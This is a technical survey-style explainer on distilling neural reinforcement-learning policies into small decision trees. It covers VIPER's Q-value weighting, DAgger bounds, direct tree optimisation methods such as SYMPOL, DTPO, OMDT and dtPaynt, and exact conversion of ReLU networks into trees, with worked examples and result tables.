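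For a network trained in another way, the substitute measures the network's confidence, not how much the choice of action affects the outcome. A state where the choice makes no difference would still get a high weight if the network gave one action a probability of 99%.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) had already combined DAgger's approach with cost-sensitive learning, which takes into account how serious each mistake is. VIPER applied this combination to trees, using Q-values that the network had already learned.

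### Two trees with the same fidelity

Suppose a game consists of ten rallies, each worth +1 or −1. Each rally involves ten decisions, nine of them harmless, with Q-values of 0.90 for the right action and 0.89 for the wrong one. The tenth is critical, with Q-values of 0.90 and −0.80. Trees A and B each make five mistakes, each in a different rally, but all of A's are in harmless states and all of B's are in critical ones.

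| | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 90 harmless states | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Mistakes in 10 critical states | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fidelity | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Expected score over ten rallies | 9.00 | 8.95 | 0.50 |

DAgger's data gives CART no basis for choosing between these trees, but VIPER's resampled data does. Harmless states have a total weight of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 and critical states have 10 × 1.7 = 17, so resampling raises the share of critical states from 10% to about 95%. On the resampled data, tree A is wrong in 0.3% of cases and tree B in 47%.

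The weights are also why VIPER's trees can be smaller. A tree that has to match the network everywhere needs tests to reproduce the network's choices even in harmless states, where those choices may be close to arbitrary. With resampling, such tests do little to improve CART's fit to the data, so it is less likely to add them.

### The policy that agrees almost everywhere and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues constructed a more extreme example. In a small version, the states form a row numbered from −9 on the left to 9 on the right. The agent starts at 0 and has 30 steps. It can move left or right, and at −8 it can also move down to an exit worth 30 points. Reaching state 9 earns 29.5 points, and reaching state −9 earns nothing. Any of these three outcomes ends the episode.

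The best policy moves left eight times and then goes down, earning 30 points. Suppose the copy can only be "always left" or "always right". Always-left agrees with the oracle in nine of the ten states it visits, but at −8 it misses the exit and enters the dead end, so it earns nothing. Always-right disagrees with the oracle in nine of the ten states it visits, but it earns 29.5 points.

As the row gets longer, always-left approaches 100% fidelity but still earns nothing, while always-right still earns almost the maximum. Bastani and colleagues therefore measure the reward lost per available step. This ranks the two policies correctly, since always-left loses 30/30 = 1 per step and always-right loses 0.5/30 = 0.017.

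However, VIPER's weights would not, because they depend on the worst possible action in each state, while the measure depends on the action the policy actually takes. In this example, attempting an unavailable action, such as going down anywhere except −8, ends the episode with no reward. The worst action is therefore worth 0 in every state from 0 to −8, and all nine states get the same weight of 30. On the oracle's path, always-left makes one mistake and always-right makes nine, so the resampled data would still favor always-left. The example is a good argument against plain fidelity, but it also shows that VIPER's weights are coarse.

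### What the bound guarantees

If a policy replaces the oracle, the total reward it loses is the sum of what it gives up at each step: the Q-value of the oracle's action minus the Q-value of its own. Tree B gives up 1.7 five times and loses 8.5 points. DAgger and Q-DAgger each have a bound on this loss:

DAgger: reward lost ≤ u × T × ε + constant

Q-DAgger: reward lost ≤ T × ε′ + constant

T is the number of steps, and the constant does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. In DAgger's bound, ε is the share of all the states collected during training on which the best available policy makes a mistake. The factor u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose in any state, if the oracle takes over afterwards. In Q-DAgger's bound, ε′ is an average over states collected in the same way, but each mistake is multiplied by the weight of its state.

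If we leave out the constants and assume that each of the two trees is the best policy available, DAgger's bound is 1.7 × 100 × 0.05 = 8.5 points for both trees, where 1.7 is u, the largest possible loss. Q-DAgger's bound is 0.05 points for tree A and 8.5 for tree B, exactly what each tree loses in this example.

DAgger's and Q-DAgger's bounds differ most on tasks where one mistake can lose all the remaining reward, such as cart-pole, where a moving cart must keep a pole balanced. On these tasks the factor u grows with T, so DAgger's bound grows with T², like the bound for plain copying. Q-DAgger's bound grows only with T, as long as the policy is accurate in the critical states. On tasks where the oracle can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and DAgger's bound is already good.

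The bound does not cover the trees that VIPER produces. The proof requires a convex loss, roughly a bowl-shaped one, so that small improvements lead to the best solution. It also requires a learning method whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The loss for a decision tree is not convex, and CART has no such guarantee. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their use of CART as a heuristic. The theory explains why the weights are sensible, but the evidence that VIPER works comes from experiments.

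Bounds of this kind can also be far too loose to use. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* copied a network for a small key-and-door game into rules. The game has only 16,944 reachable states, so the researchers could calculate everything exactly. The rules disagreed with the network about 5% of the time. A bound that assumed the worst for each disagreement allowed the scores to differ by about 990 points, although the best possible score is 0.81. The rules actually scored 0.073 higher than the network. Counting each disagreement at its calculated effect also gave a difference of 0.073, but this requires a complete list of the states and a model of the game, which larger tasks rarely have.

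### How well VIPER's trees play

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on four tasks: cart-pole, the Atari game Pong, a toy version of Pong with a wall instead of an opponent, and half-cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot runs as fast as it can.

| | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (maximum 200) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Toy Pong (maximum 250) | 250 | 250 | 31 |
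| Atari Pong (maximum 21) | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

These counts include leaves, unlike Craven's. The cart-pole tree has one test and two leaves, and the Atari Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 leaves. One test is enough to balance the pole, so cart-pole is probably too easy to show much about copying complex networks. The toy Pong result is more informative, because a tree with 15 tests replaced a network with 600 neurons, according to slides by Bastani and colleagues.

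On Atari Pong, the network took the screen image as input, while the tree took a symbolic state, a short list of named quantities. The paper describes this state as seven-dimensional but lists eight quantities: two each for the ball's position and velocity, plus the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The tree replaces only the part of the network that chooses actions, so another program has to find the ball and paddle on the screen.

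Half-cheetah needed by far the largest tree. Its actions are continuous, so the policy has to set the force of each motor instead of choosing from a short list. A tree with a fixed output at each leaf can only approximate a smooth function in steps, and a close approximation needs many leaves. The tree still reached 96% of the network's score.

To measure the effect of the weights, Bastani and colleagues also used plain DAgger to train decision trees for Pong, then compared the smallest trees from each method that reached a given score.

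| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

DAgger's trees were 4, 27 and 10 times as large as VIPER's. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER gives priority to critical states. Gaining the last point takes a much larger tree with either method, and VIPER needs six times as many nodes to score 21 as to score 20. The comparison covers only one game, though, and the paper gives no figures for how much the sizes vary between runs.

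The perfect scores are averages over a limited number of games, so they do not prove that a tree never loses. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove this for the toy Pong tree, they found a case where it missed the ball.

### Reproductions and larger tests

In an independent reproduction of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, posted online under the same title, the extracted trees also played cart-pole and toy Pong perfectly, but the toy Pong tree was considerably larger than the original's 31 nodes. Some of the difficulty came before extraction, because the paper does not give the paddle's speed and some balls were impossible to reach at the first speed tried. Training a network to play perfectly was also surprisingly hard.

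In the reproduction, two differences from DAgger improved the results: the weights, and letting the oracle play only in the first round. The reproduction describes both as new in VIPER, but Ross and colleagues had already described limiting the oracle to the first round and noted that this often works best.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), fitting about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear functions and small networks, to existing networks for three groups of tasks. DAgger clearly did better than copying recorded decisions. On simple control tasks such as cart-pole, the copies almost always matched the original networks. On simulated robots and Atari games, even the best copying method produced policies that on average performed much worse than the originals.

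Size probably explains part of the shortfall, since Kohler and colleagues allowed their trees at most 128 nodes and VIPER's Pong tree had 769. The number of inputs also mattered. Some small policies reached the score they counted as solving Pong, where the input was 20 numbers, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. No type of policy was best on every task. For example, trees did best on the Atari games, and small networks did best on the simple control tasks.

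The evidence for the weights is weaker than the evidence for DAgger. In Kohler and colleagues' tests, Q-DAgger was the best method on the Atari games, as it had been on Pong. They could not use it on the robots, because the weights require a limited set of actions to compare. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* compared VIPER's trees with CART trees trained on DAgger's data without the weights. The average scores differed by about 2 points on cart-pole, where the maximum was 500, and by about 1 on another control task. The networks had no Q-function, so the result is better evidence about the substitute than about true Q-values. The weights may help a great deal when the Q-values are good and critical states are rare, and very little otherwise.

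*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports scores for trees copied from ten networks, with tree size limited to 1,024. On eight tasks, the tree came close to the network or beat it. On the other two, both with simulated robots, it did much worse, scoring 5,023 against the network's 8,898 for the half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 for a walking robot. VIPER's half-cheetah tree kept a much larger share of its network's score, but that network scored less than half as high. Better networks may be harder to copy, although the two studies may have used different versions of the simulator.

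These trees came from the copying method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper that criticizes VIPER for growing trees too large for a person to follow by hand. The criticism applies more to the half-cheetah tree than to the toy Pong tree. Small size was not VIPER's main goal, and Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because they are faster to verify.

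### Other kinds of small policy

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) keeps VIPER's procedure but replaces the single tree with several small ones to fit slanted boundaries better. A gate computes weighted sums of the features to determine how much each tree contributes. In a stricter version, the gate selects one tree for each state. Training alternates between adjusting the gate and fitting the trees, weighting each case by how strongly the gate assigns it to the tree being fitted.

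Vasic and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a grid in which an agent should exit left if it is below the diagonal and right if it is above. VIPER's tree needed 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid. MoËT needed three nodes for every size: a gate that tests roughly whether x + y exceeds a fixed number, and two single-leaf trees. On five control tasks, they found that MoËT earned higher rewards than VIPER and disagreed with the network less often. The drawback, as with Maire's polyhedra, is that a condition on a weighted sum is harder to read.

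For continuous actions, each leaf can contain a linear function instead of a fixed action. Bastani and colleagues tested this on cart-pole with continuous forces. Their tree had three nodes, with a weighted sum of the cart's and pole's positions and speeds at each leaf, and achieved the maximum score of 200. The oracle was a classical control algorithm, so VIPER can also learn from controllers that are not neural networks.

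*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) also uses linear functions, but without a tree. The policy is a list of points, each with its own linear function. In any state, it uses the function of the nearest point. The regions closest to each point form a Voronoi diagram.

The method starts with one point and fits its linear function to the network's recorded decisions. It then looks for states that are far from their nearest point and where the linear function's action has a low Q-value. It clusters these states, puts a new point at the center of each cluster, and refits all the functions. To test the use of Q-values, Deproost and colleagues also ran a version that chose new points at random. Each score and count below is an average over 20 runs.

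| | Network's score | Score using Q-values | Score with random points | Functions using Q-values | Functions with random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

As with VIPER on Pong, the Q-values mainly made the policy smaller. The walker lost more than a quarter of its score even with over 100 functions. One possible reason is that the method learns only from the network's own runs, without DAgger's repeated rollouts. Another is that it selects states by low Q-values rather than by large gaps between Q-values, so it may add points in states where every action is bad and a better function would not help.

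In mountain car, a car with a weak engine has to roll back and forth to get up a hill. One policy for this task needed just three functions. Near the bottom of the valley, the force is −1.846 × position + 39.945 × speed − 1.567. When the car is standing still at position −0.573, this gives −0.51, a push to the left. If the car is moving right at a speed of 0.02 there, it gives +0.29, a push to the right. The policy therefore adds to the car's swing, and once the car is far enough up the right-hand slope, another function applies full force.

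The choice of input features can matter more than the form of the policy. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* also copied a network that finds a key, opens a door and reaches a goal on an 8 × 8 grid, using VIPER trees trained on two descriptions of the same states. With the row and column of each object as inputs, the trees had a median of 387 leaves and scored 0.505, compared with 0.966 for the network. With relations such as "facing the door" as inputs, they had 14 leaves and scored 0.969. On a 16 × 16 grid, which none of the trees had trained on, the trees using coordinates scored zero and those using relations scored 0.979. Computing the relational features already solves part of the task, since it includes a search for the shortest path.

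The researchers in that study also improved rules after copying them from a network. For the small key-and-door game, they deliberately stopped training some networks early and copied them into rules, which typically scored about 0.60. A program then tried changes to the rules and kept only those that raised the exact score. In 14 of 15 cases, the rules reached the best possible score of 0.81. Their typical rate of disagreement with the network rose from 29% to 32% because the changes corrected the network's mistakes.

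Tasks with several agents are harder because each agent's best action depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts VIPER to this setting. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that copying each agent separately can produce good trees but ignores how the agents coordinate. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) treats agents as teams and applies this to traffic signals at seven intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany.

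The trees can also become very large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted one CART tree per agent to 100,000 recorded decisions, using 50 input features. Each tree had about 1,800 tests when paths were limited to 15 tests, and about 4,200 when the limit was 20. Trees of that size are too large to read in full, but a reader can still trace a single decision through at most 15 or 20 tests.

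Copying also has a drawback that better data and weights cannot fully remove. A complicated network may choose actions that a small tree cannot reproduce, even when a simpler policy would score nearly as well. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) points out that a small tree can then perform poorly because it uses its few tests ineffectively. In the row of states above, a learner that could choose only "always left" or "always right" would do better to compare the scores of those two policies than to copy the oracle.

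## Learning a tree policy without copying a network

A small tree for controlling a system could be learned by searching directly for the one that earns the most reward, which may avoid the need to train a network first. Bastani and colleagues compared one such method, fitted Q-iteration, with VIPER on cart-pole. After 200,000 runs of the task, fitted Q-iteration scored only 104.3 out of 200. VIPER produced a tree with a single test that scored 200.

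Fitted Q-iteration learns Q-values by repeated regression. The program records steps of the task, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It starts with every Q-value at zero. In each round it calculates a target for every recorded step and fits a new model to the targets:

target = r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. After one round the model predicts the reward of the next step, after two rounds it predicts the reward of the next two steps, and so on. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel used trees as the model in 2005.

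Trees have a disadvantage here because Q-values are harder to represent than decisions. In a corridor of ten squares with a reward of 1 for leaving at the right-hand end, the best policy is to always move right, which a tree can represent with one leaf. But with γ = 0.9, moving right is worth 1 in the last square, 0.9 in the square before it, 0.81 in the one before that, and so on, so an exact tree of these Q-values needs ten leaves. A smaller tree averages neighbouring values, and the resulting errors enter the next round's targets.

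This does not explain the cart-pole result, because Bastani and colleagues used a small neural network for the Q-values and a tree only for the policy, and they refitted the tree at every step. The baseline was probably just weak, since cart-pole is not too hard for direct training. On a harder version with 500 steps and more randomness, Marton, Grams and colleagues trained trees directly and got the maximum score of 500 (*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, 2024). Vos and Verwer got 494 with another direct method (*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

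### When the closest tree is a bad tree

The main argument against copying is that the small tree closest to the network may be far from the best small tree, as in the earlier row of states. Suppose a car drives along a road with eight stretches. In each stretch it can take the slow lane, which always earns 0.9 points, or one of two fast lanes, A and B. One fast lane is clear and earns 1 point, and the other has a pothole and earns −4. The clear lanes are, in order, A, A, B, A, B, B, A, B. A network that has learned this order earns 8 points. The tree may have only one test, on the car's position.

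| Policy | Agreement with the network | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8 of 8 | 8.0 |
| A for four stretches, then B | 6 of 8 | −2.0 |
| A for two stretches, then the slow lane | 2 of 8 | 7.4 |

No tree with one test agrees with the network more than six times, and none earns more than 7.4 points. VIPER's weights would not help, because the worst action loses 5 points in every stretch, so every state has the same weight. The network also never uses the slow lane, so no training case has "slow lane" as its label and CART cannot put it in a leaf.

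A learner that used all the Q-values would take into account that the slow lane lowers the score by only 0.1 points per stretch. But Q-values can also lead a small tree to the wrong choice. Suppose the driver has to choose at the start between a slow road and a road with only the two fast lanes. The network's Q-values are 7.2 for the slow road and 8 for the fast one, but these are the scores expected if the network drives the rest of the way. If a one-test tree drives instead, the fast road yields −2 at best.

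The example simplifies PotholeWorld, a task from *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021). In one test, they gave VIPER a teacher policy calculated by working backward from the end of the task, instead of a network. When they limited the trees to a few levels, VIPER still trained them to imitate the teacher's lane changes, and they scored badly. The trees from their own method stayed in the slow lane.

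A smaller tree can perform almost as well as the best policy. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* gives the example of a robot in a slippery maze. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average, but a tree needs at least four levels of tests to represent it. The best tree with two levels takes 13.3 steps.

### Training trees with gradients

Many networks learn to act through policy gradients. The training program runs the policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and changes the weights slightly to make those actions more likely. This does not work directly on an ordinary tree, because a small change to a threshold usually changes no action and occasionally reverses one.

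Silva, Killian and colleagues therefore trained soft trees in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Each node applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the features and sends the input partly down both branches, so changing any weight changes the output gradually. After training, they converted the soft tree into an ordinary one, with one feature and a sharp threshold at each node. They reported that their approach matched or outperformed a neural network in every domain.

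The conversion can undo much of the training. Suppose a node computes s(10x1 + 9x2), where s is the sigmoid, and the conversion keeps only the feature with the larger weight. If x1 is 0.5 and x2 is −0.8, the total is −2.2, and the soft node sends 90% of the input down the "no" branch. The converted test, "x1 > 0", sends all of it down the "yes" branch.

In Marton and colleagues' tests, soft trees scored 500 on cart-pole before conversion and 128 after it. On a pendulum task, where scores closer to zero are better, the score fell from −310 to −1,343 after conversion. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) left converted trees out of their comparison because the trees did no better than random actions.

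Marton and colleagues' own program, SYMPOL, needs no conversion because its tree always uses sharp tests on single features. Each test rounds the output of a sigmoid to 0 or 1. When SYMPOL calculates gradients, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the sigmoid to determine which way to move the threshold. The gradients are approximate, but the user gets the same tree that earned the rewards during training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL as an extension of GradTree, which trains ordinary classification trees in the same way.

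This kind of training is unstable because changing the test at the top of the tree can send many states down different paths. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on. It also uses a neural network to estimate how good each state is, but only during training.

Vos and Verwer's 2024 program, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, it runs the current tree for a batch of 10,000 steps, calculates how a policy gradient would change the action probabilities in the states it visited, and fits a new regression tree to the changed probabilities. It keeps the new tree only if the training objective improves. In the finished policy, each leaf outputs its most probable action. The batches have to be large because each new tree replaces the old one completely and can lose good behaviour in any situation missing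 from the batch.

### Searching for the best tree

Gradient methods can get stuck on a tree that no small change improves, even if a much better tree exists. When a task is small and all its probabilities are known, a program can find the best tree of a given size and prove it is the best.

Vos and Verwer's 2023 program, OMDT, does this with mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable x(s, a) measures how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. If R(s, a) is the expected reward for that action, the program maximises

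Σ x(s, a) × R(s, a)

subject to a balance condition for every state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ × Σ P(s | s′, a) × x(s′, a)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a in s′. The last sum covers all states s′ and actions a. Under this condition, the agent leaves each state as often as it starts or arrives there.

These conditions alone would allow a policy of any complexity. OMDT adds yes-or-no variables that choose one test for each node and one action for each leaf, and it forces x(s, a) to be zero unless the leaf for state s gives action a. While searching, the solver calculates an upper limit on the score of any tree of that size. When its best tree reaches this limit, the solver has proved that no tree of that size can score higher.

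Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 tasks, limiting each tree to seven tests and eight leaves and giving VIPER a perfect teacher. After two hours, OMDT's trees were better on eight tasks, equal on three and worse on two. In the table, 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is the best possible score.

| | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
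| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In the frozen lake task, an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. On the largest lake, VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves for the right-hand side, which the teacher often crossed but the tree never reached. The tree then had too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left. More running time would not have corrected this. The guarantee that imitation eventually works well applies only if the student can represent the teacher's policy.

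The XOR result is weaker evidence against copying. In XOR, the right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. OMDT's perfect score shows that a tree of this size can represent the best policy, so a perfect copy was possible. VIPER probably missed it because CART chooses one test at a time, and neither condition is informative on its own. A better tree-learning program might have found it while still copying the teacher.

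Exact search soon becomes slow. OMDT proved its tree optimal on only seven of the 13 tasks. On tic-tac-toe, two hours of search produced a worse tree than VIPER found in 21 seconds.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* presents a faster program, dtPaynt, which examines large groups of trees together. For each group, it calculates the best policy that uses only actions available to some tree in the group, even if no single tree could choose them all. If this policy scores no better than the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the whole group. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether one tree in the group can represent the policy. If one can, it is the group's best tree; if not, dtPaynt splits the group and repeats the process on each part.

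With a 20-minute limit, dtPaynt and OMDT performed about equally well on ten small models, and dtPaynt did at least as well as OMDT on all 11 larger ones. The researchers also compared dtPaynt with dtControl, which copies an optimal policy exactly into a tree, usually in less than two seconds. For a protocol that lets computers agree on a value, dtPaynt's tree had ten tests and scored 0.93 on the same 0-to-1 scale, while the exact copy had about 38 times as many tests. dtPaynt did less well where a good policy needed more than eight levels of tests. In one maze, its tree was 25 times smaller than the exact copy but scored only 0.76.

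OMDT and dtPaynt both need a complete model of the task. The method in *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) needs only a simulator, provided that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It searches all trees up to a given size, using thresholds from a fixed grid. With 30 possible tests and two actions, there are 432,000 possible trees for a single shape with three tests, and about 1.6 billion for one with five.

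The program saves time by skipping trees that cannot behave differently from one it has already run. Suppose it has run a tree with the test "x ≥ 1", and x was never between 1 and 2 during the run. Changing the test to "x ≥ 2" would produce the same run, so the program doesn't try it. The final tree is the best one only for the chosen thresholds and starting states.

### Paying for each question

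Topin and colleagues made building the tree part of the agent's task. At the start of each decision, the agent's only information is that every feature lies between 0 and 1. For a small penalty, it can test whether a feature is above some value, which narrows that feature's range. It can also take an action in the original task, which resets the ranges and starts the next decision.

The agent must choose using only the ranges, so its policy is a decision tree. The full ranges correspond to the top node, each question to a test and each real action to a leaf. A neural network can learn this policy, and following both answers to every question then gives a tree that matches the network's policy exactly.

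The penalty controls the size of the tree. In the road example, the best one-test tree earns 7.4 points, and always taking the slow lane earns 7.2. The car would have to run the test in all eight stretches, so the test is worth including only if the penalty for each run is less than 0.025 points.

On a task that involves making items in the right order, the best version of Topin and colleagues' method scored as well as VIPER with shallower trees, averaging 3.9 levels deep compared with about 6 for VIPER. The results on PotholeWorld depended more on the learning algorithm. Staying in the slow lane earns about 45 of a possible 50 points, and VIPER averaged 46.3. One version of Topin and colleagues' method averaged 49.2 with trees almost ten levels deep. Another averaged 45.4 with trees about one level deep, so it had learned little more than to stay in the slow lane.

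In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) found that this approach can fail even on very simple problems. They used sets of 16 points that a tree with two levels of tests can classify perfectly. Neither of the two deep-learning methods they tried consistently found the best tree.

The task is hard because many different inputs fall within the same ranges, and the agent has to choose one action for all of them without seeing which input it has. Kohler, Akrour and Preux traced the failures mainly to approximating the policy or its Q-values with neural networks. For classification, they reformulated the problem so that nothing is hidden from the agent and an exact method can find the best tree, but this solution does not extend to control tasks.

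### What a teacher adds

Against all these methods, Bastani and colleagues argue that networks are easier to train than trees, and that a trained network supplies much more information than rewards do. In the earlier example of a rally with ten decisions, a learner without a teacher receives only +1 or −1 at the end, so it needs many rallies to find out which decisions matter. A teacher's Q-function gives a value for every action at each of the ten decisions.

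The teacher had to learn those values from the same rewards, so copying still requires learning from rewards, but it leaves that learning to a model that is better at it. Sometimes someone else has already trained the network. Kohler and colleagues, for example, took all their networks from a public collection.

Vos and Verwer (2024) compared DTPO and VIPER on 17 tasks and found evidence for both sides. Trees had at most 16 leaves, and each method had about 15 million steps of experience. VIPER's teacher learned by Q-learning, which estimates Q-values first and derives the policy from them. Vos and Verwer also trained a network by policy gradients, which DTPO uses too.

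| | VIPER's teacher | VIPER | Policy-gradient network | DTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Pendulum | −154 | −207 | −149 | −628 |
| 3D navigation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

VIPER had the higher average on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, but each task had only three runs and several differences were small. The frozen lake result supports Bastani and colleagues' argument, because the only reward comes at the goal. In 3D navigation the teacher learned nothing useful, so the tree copied from it didn't either. On 11 of the 17 tasks, the better tree used the same kind of learning as the better network. The comparison is therefore partly between Q-learning and policy gradients, and VIPER might have done well at navigation with a different teacher. Tic-tac-toe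 is clearer evidence for direct training, because VIPER had an excellent teacher and still produced the worse tree.

Direct training helps most when the tree must be very small. On the largest frozen lake, VIPER did badly with eight leaves, even with a perfect teacher, but with 16 leaves it nearly matched the network it copied. Vos and Verwer found that DTPO and VIPER performed about equally well with 128 leaves.

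Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with VIPER trees limited to five or eight levels. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes on the control tasks. Trees copied with plain DAgger had about 60 nodes with five levels and 290 with eight.

| | Network | SYMPOL | VIPER, 5 levels | VIPER, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 457 | 480 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −72 | −80 | −77 | −75 |
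| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −200 | −169 |
| Key and door | 0.963 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| Empty grid, random start | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.651 | 0.845 |
| Grid with lava | 0.760 | 0.953 | 0.456 | 0.801 |

SYMPOL did much better on the lander and two of the grids, and about equally well on acrobot and the key-and-door task, but its lander score was still far below the network's. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports a lander score of 233 for a copied tree, although its teacher scored only 149. This suggests that copying can work well on the lander when the tree is allowed to be large. It doesn't show that copying is better at the same size, because the copied tree could be much larger and its tests could combine several features.

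A high-scoring teacher can be hard to copy. When Marton and colleagues trained the cart-pole network with a different policy-gradient algorithm, it again scored 500, but an eight-level tree copied from it with DAgger scored only 223, down from 476. SYMPOL scored 500 with both algorithms. The researchers suggest that the second network's policy may have been less settled, but did not test this.

Neither Marton and colleagues nor Vos and Verwer tested direct training on Atari games or walking robots. Copying has also been studied more. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers papers up to 2024, lists 17 works that copy a policy into a tree and 10 that learn a tree directly.

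Copying and direct optimisation can also be combined. For a model with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt's developers started with an exact copy with 236 tests. They then searched for smaller replacements for parts of the tree, judging each by the reward the whole tree would earn. The final tree had 22 tests and lost less than 1% of the performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* also starts from copied trees and optimises them further.

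## Whether a compact set of rules can describe a complex network

Thrun wrote at the end of his 1994 paper, "Neural networks are their own best description." He thought rules might not suit a complex network's behaviour at all, and he doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into rule sets both accurate and compact.

He was right about arbitrary networks, at least if each condition in a rule may test only one input. Zilke's hand-built network, for example, detects whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. Changing any one input changes the output, so a correct rule must test all eight and therefore covers only one case. The output is "odd" in 128 of the 256 cases, so an exact description takes 128 rules with eight conditions each. With 30 inputs, it would take about 537 million rules, although a network with fewer than 100 hidden units can compute the answer.

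In a language that allows counting, however, the single rule "yes if an odd number of inputs are on" is enough. M-of-N rules shortened the DNA rule sets for a similar reason. So whether a compact set of rules can describe a complex network, which Thrun doubted, depends on both the network and the kinds of conditions the rules can express.

### An exact tree for any ReLU network

Villani and McBurney (2023) prove in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* that every feedforward ReLU network can be written exactly as a decision tree, if the tree's tests may use weighted sums of the inputs. Like Lal and Mithal, they use the fact that the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs once it is known which units are on. The tree therefore tests whether each unit is on, one after another, and each leaf holds the formula that applies.

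Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). Its output is h1 − h2, and it classifies an input as "yes" if the output exceeds 0.2.

| h1 | h2 | Output | Answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | never |
| off | on | x2 − x1 | never |
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 > 1.2 |
| on | on | 2x2 − 1 | x2 > 0.6 |

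Two units give four combinations, so the tree for the output has four leaves. For the yes-or-no answer, the two "never" leaves merge and the other two need one more test each:

```
if x1 + x2 <= 1: no
else if x1 <= x2:
    if x1 + x2 > 1.2: yes, else no
else:
    if x2 > 0.6: yes, else no
```

Each further unit can double the number of leaves, so n units give up to 2ⁿ leaves, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 4.3 billion for 32. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) use a related kind of network, built from the slopes of a ReLU network. They show that M units are enough to represent a weighted-sum tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the branches share their weights. In this sense Thrun's remark is literally true, since the network is a shorter description than the tree.

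The tests are also hard to read. A two-input test such as "x1 + x2 > 1" is clear, but with 20 inputs each test has 20 weights and a threshold, so a path through 32 units contains 672 numbers. In deeper layers, the weights differ from branch to branch because they depend on which earlier units are on. A tree limited to single-feature tests would be easier to follow, but it can only approximate a slanted boundary such as x1 = x2.

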